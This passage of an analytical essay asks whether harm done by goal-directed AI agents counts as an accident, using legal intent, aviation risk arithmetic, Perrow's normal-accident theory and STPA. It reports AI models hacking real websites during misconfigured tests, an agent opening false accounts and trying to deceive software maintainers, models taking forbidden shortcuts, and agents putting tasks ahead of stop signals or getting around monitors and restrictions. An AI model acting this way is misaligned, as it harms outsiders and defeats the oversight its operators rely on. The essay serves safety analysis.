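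Italian courts faced a case much closer to a developer's. In 2007, a fire at a ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin killed seven workers. The company was planning to close the plant and had put off fire precautions there. A trial court convicted the head of the Italian subsidiary of intentional homicide because it found he had accepted the risk of a deadly fire. An appeal court reduced this to negligent homicide, and Italy's highest court agreed in 2014 that he had not acted with *dolus eventualis*. The judges all thought he was seriously at fault, but they disagreed about whether the deaths were legally intentional.

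Under one traditional test, a person accepted a harm if they would have gone ahead even had the harm been certain. The test is hard to apply to the men with the strap, but it gives fairly clear answers for developers. A company would probably not release an agent that was certain to shut down a hospital. It might well release one that was certain to submit a few false forms a year, because the sales would outweigh the embarrassment. By this test, the developer accepts the small, frequent harms and only gambles on the large one, yet most people would probably consider the gamble the worse decision.

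The phrase "foresaw the risk and accepted it" can therefore describe different states of mind. Accepting a risk of harm means going ahead despite the risk, whereas *dolus eventualis* requires accepting the harm itself if it occurs.

### Why engineers expect accidents

Safety engineers routinely accept risks in writing. Singhal cites ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for writers of safety standards, which defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and current social values determine what is tolerable. Designers are also expected to anticipate misuse that follows from predictable human behaviour. By this definition, a product can be safe even if its makers know it will occasionally hurt someone.

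Aviation regulators set a numerical limit on the risk they accept. Any single kind of catastrophic system failure in a large airliner must be "extremely improbable", which American and European guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them.

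Multiplying a rate by the amount of use gives the number of events to expect:

**Expected events = rate per hour × hours of use**

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years will fly 90 million hours. If a type of failure is exactly at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour, there is about a 9% chance that it ever happens in the fleet. If the design had a hundred such types of failure, the expected number of failures would be nine, and the chance of getting through the 30 years without one would be about 1 in 8,000. Real designs usually do better than the limit, but a manufacturer can meet the requirement for every failure on the list and still have good reason to expect a crash.

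The calculation predicts how many crashes there will be, but not which flight will crash or when. An engineer who knew which flight would crash would ground the aircraft. So someone can foresee how often crashes will happen even though each one is unplanned and unexpected when it comes, as with the railway company's level-crossing collisions. Erich Grunewald made much the same point to Krueger about aircraft makers, who usually take the risk of a crash very seriously.

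There is a more basic reason why, in engineering, foreseeing a failure can't stop it from being an accident. Hazard analysis consists of foreseeing what could go wrong. If foreseen failures didn't count as accidents, an analysis that foresaw every failure would reduce the number of accidents to zero even if it prevented no crashes.

The 737 MAX shows the limits of this defence. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected it. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened about three months after the estimate. Although nobody foresaw that particular crash, the estimate was for a known fault with a known remedy, not for the risk that remains when a design meets its safety target. Each week the aircraft flew,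 the agency was again choosing to wait for the remedy. Both crashes are accidents under ICAO's definition, but the second is much harder to excuse.

### The same sum for an AI system

Developers could in principle do this calculation for goal-directed harm. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a misconfiguration left Claude connected to the internet on 141,006 occasions during tests, and it hacked real websites in three incidents. That is about one incident per 47,000 occasions. At that rate, a million similar runs would produce about 21 incidents, though the plausible range is about 4 to 62 because the estimate rests on only three.

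The rate measured in these tests might not hold in ordinary use. The tests involved cybersecurity tasks with safeguards switched off, and most customers ask for nothing like that. A model's rate also depends heavily on the task and the options available to it, whereas an aircraft part wears out at much the same rate whatever the airline wants it to do.

Scale creates a further problem for the Code's second grade. Over a million runs, a developer with this evidence would be practically certain that somebody's computer would be broken into. If that certainty means the developer causes the break-ins knowingly, then a manufacturer of airliners knowingly kills passengers, which hardly anyone believes. The manufacturer foresees no less than the developer, but a public authority set the acceptable rate of fatal accidents, and the manufacturer had to show that its design met that rate before the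 airliner could carry passengers.

Singhal argues that this is what AI developers lack. They choose their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Meta, for example, commits to going ahead only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but Meta decides what is acceptable. If Singhal is right, a better version of Krueger's complaint withstands the engineers' reply. Every manufacturer foresees and accepts some risks, so the objection is that such a developer accepted the risk on behalf of people who had no say.

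### What developers disclose in advance

It used to be hard to show what a developer had foreseen, but some developers now publish the risks they see. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covered Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of the model in the fake-accounts incident. Anthropic had observed in Mythos Preview a willingness to "perform misaligned actions in service of completing difficult tasks". Anthropic called this willingness undesirable but did not believe it significantly raised the risk of seriously harmful actions.

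Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents (the break-ins during misconfigured tests and Mythos 5's conduct in AISI's test) to weak operational security combined with two tendencies in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. It adds that Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. Anthropic had therefore foreseen this kind of conduct, but not that an outside firm's test environment would be connected to the internet by mistake.

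Anthropic had earlier described the incidents differently. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, including one about a letter to Congress that Anthropic later walked back. According to Calvin, the letter said the hacking was best understood as a result of the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the matter could have been handled better. The letter made the incidents sound like an ordinary accident, in which a wrong setting led to an unlucky result. By the end of August, the company was saying that the wrong setting had exposed a fault it already knew about, which is less comfortable to admit and probably closer to the truth.

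Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, builds this kind of foresight into its method. It separates known misalignment from unknown, and one of its main claims is that "expected harm from known misalignment is low". As Mowshowitz paraphrases the definitions, misalignment is known if there is reason to think it probably exists, and harm-inducing if it causes expected harm, whether or not the harm is intended. Honest mistakes and sloppy code don't count as misalignment. For each kind of misalignment, the report breaks the risk into three factors:

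**Risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent**

As an invented example, if misalignment has a 10% chance of occurring and would do £1 billion of damage, and safeguards would stop 95% of that damage, the expected damage is £5 million. Mowshowitz accepts the arithmetic but doubts that anyone can measure the inputs.

Anthropic rates its risk in words rather than with a figure like aviation's one in a billion. In August it raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The rating concerns catastrophic harm, so a false police tip or a fake account would barely affect it, except as a sign of something worse. A developer can therefore rate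 its risk as low and still expect a fair number of incidents like those on record.

Some of the risks Anthropic foresees are even vaguer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in safeguards that the company overlooked for so long that it later corrected its February risk rating, also from "very low" to "low". Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, but concluded that there were more likely to be "other, similar issues unknown to us". If one of those issues causes harm next year, the company will have foreseen it only as a driver foresees having a puncture some day. Foresight that general doesn't stop the harm from being an accident, though it does give the company good reason to look for such issues.

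METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August rating from outside Anthropic. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave low risk as their best guess, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

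This affects how much a developer can claim to have foreseen. An airliner's failure rate is useful because engineers would probably notice if it were wrong by a factor of a hundred. If Anthropic's methods might produce a "low" rating whether or not the risk was low, then accepting the risk because of that rating is closer to trusting that things will turn out well. Jurkovic and colleagues based their "relatively lightweight" review solely on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

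### The case for dropping the word

People in medicine and road safety argued over the word "accident" long before Krueger did. In 2001, the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, announced that it would ban the word. Its editors argued that readers take an accident to be unpredictable, and therefore unavoidable, while most injuries and the events that cause them are predictable and preventable. The US road safety agency had begun a campaign in 1997 to replace the word with "crash". The Associated Press advises journalists to avoid "accident" when somebody alleges or proves negligence, because some readers may think the word clears the person responsible.

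Coutu brought this usage into the AI dispute. He suggested that, to a road safety specialist, "it was an accident" means that the speaker didn't do it on purpose, didn't see it coming and shouldn't be blamed. He still accepted the word "accidentally", and would call a collision "accidental" if nobody caused it deliberately, but he could not think of any event he would call an accident.

The *BMJ*'s argument is strong against the everyday sense of "accident" but much weaker against the engineering sense. Most of the safety definitions don't require an accident to be unpredictable, and the engineers who use them work to prevent accidents. But the public, juries and legislators don't read those definitions, so a developer that announces an "accident" benefits from the everyday sense, whatever its engineers meant.

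*Proposal*, an online post from the same year as Krueger's, recommended describing the danger from unaligned AI as an accident risk, like the risk from heavy machinery. Its reasoning is almost the opposite of Krueger's. With heavy machinery, nobody accepts the maker's good intentions or one expert's brilliant safety plan as enough, so the post argued that the comparison should lead people to demand proper risk management. One commenter objected that a hostile AI system is frightening because it has agency, which makes the situation more like a war.

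Replacing the word "accident" has been difficult. Someone in the Krueger discussion proposed "disaster", but Bensinger pointed out that deliberately using AI to kill many people would also be a disaster. Krueger thought "unintentional" would be better in most cases. It keeps the distinction that Byrnes needed without suggesting that nobody foresaw the harm, but it again raises the question of whose intention is meant.

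"Crash" is a useful word for road incidents because it describes what happened without saying what caused it. No single word does this for AI incidents, which take many forms, but a developer can usually be just as concrete. It can tell the public what happened and what it knew without using the word "accident", for example by saying "The model broke into three companies' computers, and we had seen it try similar things in testing."

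## Can normal-accident theory explain harm that one component pursues?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies are bound to have accidents eventually, however careful people are, because small failures will combine in ways nobody expected. For example, an AI developer may know that its model sometimes breaks rules to finish a task, and a testing team may know that network settings are sometimes wrong, yet nobody may foresee what happens when the two problems occur together.

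Normal-accident theory explains a good deal about AI incidents. But in the theory, failures combine by chance, whereas a system that pursues a goal may look for such combinations.

### How small failures become an accident

Perrow divided a technology into four levels. In a nuclear power station, a valve is a part, a steam generator is a unit, a cooling circuit is a subsystem, and the station is the whole system. According to *Book Review*, a summary of the 1984 edition for an Ohio University course, Perrow called a disruption an incident if it stayed within a part or unit, and an accident if it reached a subsystem or the whole system.

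Most accidents are component-failure accidents, in which one or more failures follow a sequence that designers anticipated. In a system accident, or normal accident, several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. American nuclear operators filed about 3,000 event reports a year. Perrow estimated that a tenth described accidents and that perhaps 5% or 10% of those were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year.

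Two features make a system prone to such accidents. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect each other in hidden or unfamiliar ways. *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a blog's extracts from the 1999 edition, describes an oil tanker that scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. Oil seeped through the gash into the pump room, leaked past a seal into the hot engine room, evaporated and exploded. The crew could not have known that a slight jolt had connected the tank to the engines.

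The other feature is tight coupling, where steps follow each other quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes. Perrow (2001) compares a dam and a university in *Accidents, Normal*. A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can isolate a failed part, but people can understand what went wrong. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

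### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The accident began when pumps in one of the cooling circuits stopped, probably because about a cup of leaked water had caused a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but no water got through because maintenance workers had left two valves closed. A repair tag hid one of the lights that would have shown they were closed. A relief valve then opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor and stuck open, but a light on the control panel indicated that it had closed.

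All this happened within 13 seconds. The operators then saw a gauge rising and took it to mean that part of the system was about to overfill. They cut back the emergency cooling, as they had been trained to do, and over half of the core melted.

The operators might have avoided this mistake if a warning had reached them. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow describes how operators at a similar plant in Ohio had cut back the cooling in the same way 18 months earlier. An engineer at the company that built both reactors wrote a memo proposing a warning to other plants. Colleagues passed it from office to office, one of them treated it as a low priority, and the company sent it out only after the accident. Perrow thought everyone had followed normal procedure. Complex plants produce far more warnings than accidents, so people usually can't tell which warnings matter until afterwards.

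Adding safeguards may not help, because each one brings new parts that can fail or mislead. The plant at Three Mile Island had installed the misleading light as an improvement after the relief valve failed once before. The light showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal added as a safety device broke loose, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt.

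Claude's break-ins during misconfigured tests fit this pattern quite well, because a tendency Anthropic already knew about combined with an ordinary mistake in the network settings.

### What Perrow wrote about intent

*Book Review* lists "unintended" first among the features of an accident, though this is the reviewer's summary. Perrow's own wording is more specific. In the extracts from the 1999 edition, he writes of complex interactions that "no one intended them to be linked". In 2001 he wrote that in the typical system accident "no one did anything seriously wrong", and *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow 2012) defines a normal accident as one where "everyone tries very hard to play safe".

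Perrow applied the term "normal accident" strictly. Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima did not qualify in his view, because people had made large mistakes or managers had ignored warnings. He had a separate category for "calculated risk" accidents, in which the owners knew about a risk and took it. A developer that releases a model with a known harmful tendency might belong there. Perrow found the category troublesome because, in a sense, people calculate every risk they know about.

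"Everyone" in Perrow's definition evidently means people. If an AI agent counts as equipment, harm it pursues could still be a normal accident, as long as the designers, managers and operators were careful.

The theory can also cover deliberate acts. Perrow admired Scott Snook's study of how two American fighters shot down two friendly helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. The pilots fired on purpose, but they had misidentified the helicopters. Many small mistakes and mismatches between organisations had led to the shooting, and nobody had arranged them to cause it.

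In AISI's fake-accounts test, by contrast, Mythos 5 tried to link the test network with a stranger's software project because it needed the data, although nobody at AISI intended the two to be linked.

An analyst could still call this a normal accident by treating the agent as one more part that behaved unexpectedly. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that whether a normal accident occurred always depends on how the analyst defines the system, and that a different definition can reverse the answer. AISI's boundary puts the agent inside the system, which makes the label fit but doesn't explain why the agent chose that project or kept going when the maintainers objected.

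Perrow knew that people have purposes of their own. *Thinking about disaster* (2011) quotes his view that organisations are "tools that can be used by those within and without them" for purposes unrelated to their announced goals. Much of his other work was about power, but when he studied Three Mile Island, he decided that "something other than power was at work here". He designed the theory for outcomes that nobody's purposes could explain, which is probably why it explains so little about a component that has a purpose.

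### How researchers have applied the theory to AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, argues that AI systems could be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Many AI systems are opaque, so operators cannot see why they fail, and many act too quickly for a person to step in. Monitoring software and automatic shut-offs can increase the risk by adding more interacting parts. Maas expects the greatest danger where rivals' systems interact, as in financial markets or on a battlefield, because competitors gain an advantage from speed.

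This argument doesn't depend on an AI system having aims of its own. The conflicting objectives Maas discusses are those of developers, trainers and operators, who must weigh safety against deadlines and performance. But one of Maas's examples comes close to the AISI case: AI systems for testing computer security, which people may design to find "unintuitive" solutions and try them quickly. Such a system would search for surprises, which no part of a nuclear plant does.

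Williams and Yampolskiy consider a system's aims in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), but they take the idea from AI safety research and use it alongside Perrow's theory. One of their examples is reward hacking, which they trace to the difference between the system's goal and its designers'.

They also reviewed 92 incidents in a public database. Eight involved some malicious intent, and the AI could be seen as the malicious agent in only two. In one, the computer-controlled opponents in a video game exploited a bug to overpower human players. In the other, bots on Wikipedia kept countering each other's edits. Two in 92 is a small share, but the review predates AI agents that can open accounts and run commands on other people's servers.

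The Wikipedia case suits Perrow's theory better than the video game does. Each bot made the edits it was built to make, and the endless dispute came from their interaction. In the video game, the computer-controlled players won by exploiting the bug. Researchers can therefore apply the theory to systems that have goals, as long as the harm comes from how the goals interact and no system needed the harm to achieve its goal.

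In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) divide failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, according to the agents' incentives. Miscoordination is closest to a normal accident, because the agents have compatible goals but still interfere with each other. Collusion is furthest from one, because the harm results from the agents' successful cooperation.

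### Chance failures and chosen ones

The difference between a chance combination and a chosen one can be very large. Suppose four barriers stand between a system and a loss, and each is down on one occasion in ten. If they fail independently, the chance that all four are down together is:

**1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000**

Now suppose a single condition, such as a power cut, disables all four and is the only reason any of them fails. All four then fail together on one occasion in ten. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and Perrow discussed it at length, so his theory already covers this part of the problem.

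A loss also requires something dangerous to happen while the barriers are down. A natural hazard, such as a pressure surge, might arise by chance on one in 100 such occasions. A system that pursues a goal might instead notice that the barriers are down and act then.

| | A hazard arises by chance on one occasion in 100 | The system acts whenever all four barriers are down |
|---|---|---|
| **The barriers fail independently** | 1 loss in 1,000,000 occasions | 1 in 10,000 |
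| **One condition defeats all four** | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |

The shared condition makes a loss 1,000 times as likely, and a component that acts at the right moment multiplies that likelihood by another 100. An engineer who wrongly assumed independent barriers and a random hazard would expect a loss on one occasion in a million, when the rate could be one in ten.

One in ten is the worst case under these assumptions. If the system recognised the condition only half the time, or acted on it only half the time, the figure would fall to one in 20. The true figure could also be worse than one in ten, because the estimate uses failure rates from a period when nothing was working against the barriers, and those rates no longer apply if the system can bring about the condition itself.

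Persistence helps such a system even when the barriers are independent. If all four must fail on the same attempt, it will need 10,000 attempts on average. But if it can work on one barrier at a time and keep its progress, it will need about ten attempts for each, or 40 in total.

Safety engineers often picture barriers as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes move around. An accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes straight through. Williams and Yampolskiy use this picture to explain why accidents become likely over a long enough time. The picture suits a hazard that travels in a straight line, but a goal-directed system could get through one slice and then look for a hole in the next.

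Testing has a similar problem, because random disturbances may never produce the combination that a search would find. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI system with disturbances chosen to make it fail, which exposed failures that would otherwise have been extremely unlikely to appear.

Barriers can also change how often a system tries to get around the rules. In the office tasks that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed, models took forbidden shortcuts far more often when the official route was blocked. By contrast, closing a valve as a precaution doesn't make pressure surges elsewhere more frequent.

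### When a guard is the threat

The political scientist Scott Sagan came closer to the problem of a component that turns against its own system. He studied accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. Perrow credits him with showing that group interests inside the organisations involved helped make accidents inevitable by making training less effective and often preventing people from learning from earlier accidents. Sagan later argued that backups and safety devices may do more harm than good.

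In a 2004 article about guards at nuclear sites, Sagan extended this argument to insiders. Each added guard makes it harder for attackers to get in, but is also another person with access who might help them. Suppose each guard independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of helping attackers. The chance that at least one does is about 1% with ten guards and nearly 10% with 100. The extra guards may still be worth having, but only if they prevent more harm than one of them could do.

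People who guard the same thing may also share a motive to betray it. In 1984, two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards shot her dead, a case that Sagan and Matthew Bunn discuss in a later guide to insider threats. A second guard is a poor check on the first if both have the same grievance. A developer that uses copies of one model to monitor each other should probably worry about this too, since whatever leads one copy to break a rule may lead another to excuse it.

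Insiders can even use the safeguards, as the Germanwings co-pilot did when he kept the captain out with a door designed to stop hijackers.

Sagan's insiders still differ from an agent like Mythos 5. A disloyal guard has a motive that conflicts with the job, so an employer can look for signs of one, such as debts, grievances or contacts with extremists. A similar check might have found nothing wrong with Mythos 5, which was apparently trying to do its job.

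### Does the remedy depend on the cause?

Perrow's advice may still be useful where his explanation is incomplete, because people can follow the advice without knowing what will start the next disaster. When a technology could kill hundreds of people at once, he recommended making it simpler and more loosely coupled, reducing its scale or abandoning it.

Perrow applied this thinking to deliberate harm in *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), which covers natural disasters, industrial disasters and terrorism. *Risky business*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that intent separates terrorism from industrial disasters, but that we can assess all three by their consequences instead of their causes. According to a review in American Scientist, Perrow thought the United States was vulnerable to all of them partly because it had concentrated dangerous substances near people. Moving a tank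 of toxic gas away from a town saves lives whether the tank leaks, a flood breaks it open or somebody blows it up.

Even critics of the theory accept much of this advice. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree that backups add complexity, but reject Perrow's conclusion that accidents are inevitable. They argue that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, when engineers can also replace hazardous materials, remove unnecessary complexity and separate parts that don't need to be connected. They also point out that a ship can carry lifeboats even if nobody has predicted everything that might sink it.

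The same is true of some precautions for AI. An agent with no connection to outside networks can't attack a stranger's software through them, either by mistake or by choice. Delays also help. Maas notes that when an algorithm advises a court on sentencing, the court acts slowly enough for people to have some chance of catching an error.

But loosening a system can also create opportunities for a component that pursues a goal. Perrow valued loosely coupled systems partly because they offer several ways to reach the same result, so people can improvise when one way fails. Even at Three Mile Island, which was tightly coupled, staff kept the coolant moving with two pumps not designed for that purpose. An AI agent can improvise too, as Mythos 5 did when it turned to outside software after the permitted methods had failed. A system with more spare routes would have given it more to try.

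Engineers therefore have to distinguish two kinds of loosening. Cutting a connection limits the damage from both chance failures and deliberate ones. Spare capacity and alternative routes protect against chance failures, but they help against a goal-directed system only if people can use them and the system can't.

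## Can systems-theoretic models treat a system's own goals as one more cause?

Keeping a spare route open to people but closed to an AI agent is a matter of control. Nancy Leveson, a critic of normal-accident theory, built her Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) around control. STAMP treats a loss as a failure to keep a system's behaviour within safe limits, whether or not any part broke. That seems to allow for a component that works perfectly but pursues the wrong goal.

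### How STAMP works

In most accident models, accidents start with a component failure. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) accepts this assumption for simple electromechanical machines but not for modern systems that combine people, organisations and software.

Leveson and Thomas describe a US Navy pilot who carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and firing a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. Every part worked as designed. The software also found a better way to carry out the command, so the case resembles the AI cases, though it is simpler.

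STAMP describes such systems as control loops. A controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller has a process model, which is its picture of the process, and a control algorithm, which it uses to choose actions. In a program, the process model may be a few stored numbers, so having one doesn't require consciousness.

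| Part of the loop | Air traffic control | A company's coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Controller** | An air traffic controller | The engineer who supervises the agent |
| **Controlled process** | Aircraft near an airport | The agent and its work |
| **Control action** | An instruction to turn or climb | An instruction, a change of permissions or a shutdown command |
| **Feedback** | Radar and radio calls | Activity logs, the agent's reports and the finished code |
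| **Process model** | The controller's picture of where each aircraft is | The engineer's picture of what the agent has done and is trying to do |
| **Control algorithm** | Rules and training for choosing an instruction | The engineer's way of deciding when to step in |
| **Safety constraint** | Aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart | The agent must not act on other people's websites without permission |

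A loss occurs when nothing in the structure enforces a necessary constraint. On the Mars Polar Lander, sensors sent false touchdown signals as the landing legs unfolded. The software's process model then wrongly showed that the craft had landed, so the software applied a sound rule, "cut the engines after landing", 40 metres above the surface.

Control loops can also be layered. A regulator controls an airline, which controls its crews, who control an autopilot. A coding agent is both a controlled process and a controller, because an engineer controls it while it controls the code it edits.

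STPA, the hazard analysis built on STAMP, has four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, work out how each control action could be unsafe, and look for scenarios that would explain the unsafe actions. An action can be unsafe if a controller fails to take it, takes it in the wrong circumstances or at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late.

Leveson's slides *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World* report hundreds of comparisons that favoured STPA over older methods. In an experiment on a nuclear plant, two graduate students spent two weeks on the work, and only STPA found an accident that had happened there without the analysts knowing about it. This is good evidence that the method finds dangerous interactions, although Leveson, who wrote the summary, invented the method. It is weaker evidence of how well the method handles a component that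 looks for ways around its controls.

### A definition that leaves the cause open

Leveson (2020) observes that definitions are man-made, so people should judge them by whether they help to solve the problem. For both safety and security, she defines an accident as any "undesired or unplanned event" that results in a loss, and the system's stakeholders decide what counts as a loss. This definition does not limit the causes. An explosion at a chemical plant does the same harm whether somebody caused it deliberately or by mistake, so she concludes that intentionality "is not very important" for preventing losses and only adds some scenarios to the analysis.

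Her main example is Stuxnet, a malicious program that targeted centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The hazard was that centrifuges would spin too fast, so the constraint was that they must never exceed their maximum speed. The unsafe control action was a command to speed up when they were already at the maximum. A controller might give that command because its process model showed a lower speed than the real one. Either a faulty sensor or an attacker could cause this error, and a mechanical limiter would protect the centrifuges in both cases.

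The example supports her argument about which constraint to enforce, but she doesn't emphasise that malicious software can't alter a mechanical limiter. If engineers had put the limit in the control software, it would have stopped an unintentional error but perhaps not an attacker who could change the program. So although intent may matter little when engineers choose the constraint, it matters when they decide where to put the safeguard.

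The word "or" in her definition also matters. Her slides and a presentation published by AVIATE (2024) at the University of Illinois instead use "undesired and unplanned". Both include intentional losses, which fits the "and" wording only if "unplanned" means unplanned by the stakeholders.

| Event | "And", if anyone's plan counts | "And", if only the stakeholders' plans count | "Or", from the stakeholders' viewpoint |
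|---|---|---|---|
| **A worn pump leaks.** | Accident | Accident | Accident |
| **A saboteur breaks the pump.** | Not an accident | Accident | Accident |
| **An AI agent disables the pump to save power.** | Depends on whether the agent can plan | Accident | Accident |
| **Operators reluctantly release some gas to prevent an explosion.** | Not an accident | Not an accident | Accident, if the release causes a loss |

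The definition with "or" handles goal-directed harm most simply. The harm is an accident because the stakeholders didn't want it, and nobody has to decide whether a machine can plan. But this definition also includes some harms that responsible people chose as the lesser evil. Leveson traces her broad definition to the American defence industry after the Second World War, but the current military standard limits mishaps to unintentional harm.

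*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) avoids the word "accident" to cover deliberate misuse, but defines an "incident" as undesired, unacceptable and "unplanned", which again leaves unclear whose plan counts.

The usual division between safety and security doesn't fit these cases either, because it pairs unintentional acts with benevolent actors and intentional acts with malevolent ones. An agent that opens a false account to finish its work acts intentionally but without malevolence, so it fits neither pair. With STAMP, analysts don't have to assign the case to safety or security before they begin.

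### A short STPA for a coding agent

Suppose a travel company uses a coding agent to maintain a program that compares ferry fares. The agent can read ferry operators' websites and submit forms on them. One operator shows its fares only to registered customers and prohibits automated accounts.

The company wants to prevent two losses: damage to people or businesses outside the company, and damage to its own legal standing. The hazard is that the agent is acting on an outside website in ways the site's owner doesn't allow. The first constraint is the reverse of the hazard, that the agent must not act in those ways. The second is that if the agent does so anyway, staff must be able to detect the conduct and stop it before the damage spreads.

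Two of the control actions are the agent submitting a form and the engineer deciding to cut off the agent's web access. Each can be unsafe in any of the four ways.

| How the action becomes unsafe | The agent submits a form | The engineer cuts off web access |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody takes it when it is needed** | The agent doesn't cancel a booking it made during a test. | The engineer leaves access on while the agent misuses a site. |
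| **Somebody takes it in the wrong circumstances** | The agent opens an account under a false name. | The engineer interrupts a cancellation, so the booking stays in place. |
| **The timing or order is wrong** | The agent submits the form before the engineer approves it. | The engineer acts after the agent has opened the account. |
| **It lasts too long or ends too soon** | The agent resubmits the form until the site slows down. | The engineer restores access before anyone has found the cause. |

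None of these entries covers why the agent acted. The analyst considers that only in the last step, when looking for explanations. The false account has several possible explanations.

| Why the agent opens a false account | Is its information about the site correct? | Would better information stop it? | Would a block on submitting forms stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Its instructions wrongly describe the site as a test copy.** | No | Probably | Yes |
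| **It has the rules, but an account is the quickest way to get the fares.** | Yes | Not reliably | Yes, unless it finds another way |
| **An outsider who wants to harm the operator has hidden instructions in a web page, and the agent follows them.** | Perhaps | Only if the agent treats the instructions as untrustworthy | Yes, unless the outsider or the agent finds another way |
| **A fault in training has led it to pursue disruption of the ferry operator.** | Yes | No | Yes, unless it finds another way |

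Only the last two scenarios involve an aim to harm somebody, and in one of them the aim is a person's. The same block works against all four scenarios, as Leveson would predict. The company can install it without deciding whether the agent is confused, overeager or hostile.

The block then becomes part of the control structure, so the analyst has to examine it too. Another program may be able to submit forms for the agent, or a manager may lift the block to meet a deadline. Unless the agent is merely confused, it or an outsider may look for such a gap. The company should therefore test the block against a system that is trying to finish the job.

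In the second scenario, the company could also add a remedy that is easier than the block: giving the agent an approved way to report that it can't get the fares. The agent would then have less reason to open the account. A similar option greatly reduced forbidden shortcuts in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' office tests. Reporting would do little against an agent that wanted to disrupt the operator.

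### What analysts found when they tried this on advanced AI

Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of an AI company that uses a language-model agent for internal research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. Other models and a human auditor check the agent's work. Mylius identified 18 hazards and worked through four unsafe control actions as examples.

The same analysis covers a technical fault, a conflict between people's goals, and purposeful conduct by an AI system, without a separate method for each. A software bug makes a safeguard ineffective, staff put off a shutdown to finish important work, and the agent persuades the human auditor to approve something suspicious. Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss, but didn't test this by having a second team apply another method to the same problem, and doesn't claim that only STPA could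 have found these causes.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used public documents to analyse a generic AI developer that uses a coding agent internally. They produced about 250 loss scenarios with the help of a language model, then reduced them to 35 general types. Some concern people, such as an overseer who trusts the agent too much after months of good work. In others, an agent puts finishing a task ahead of a stop signal or finds a way around a restriction.

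Delay was a recurring problem. According to public descriptions of one monitoring system, human review happens about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds could take 180 more actions in that time. A correct shutdown command may then arrive too late, even though the monitor, the reviewer and the shutdown mechanism all worked.

Carlucci and colleagues used a related method, which looks for gaps in a planned control structure. They found that the published safety frameworks named somebody who could authorise temporary deployment of a model before a full audit, but nobody with the matching power to restrict its use. They stress that such a person may exist without appearing in public documents. They had no operational data, so they did not rank the dangers or confirm that any of them occurs in practice.

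Carlucci and colleagues' choice of stakeholders also affects the result. They count losses to the developer, such as lost revenue, reputation or control over its code, so harm to a stranger counts only if it affects the company. If AISI had used such a list before its cybersecurity test, Mythos 5's attempt to deceive open-source maintainers would have counted mainly as a threat to AISI's reputation. Carlucci and colleagues chose the narrow boundary to keep the analysis manageable, and they leave harm to society to a higher level of analysis. Still, a definition based on losses to "stakeholders" covers harm to outsiders only if the analyst includes them as stakeholders.

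### When the beliefs are true and the goal is wrong

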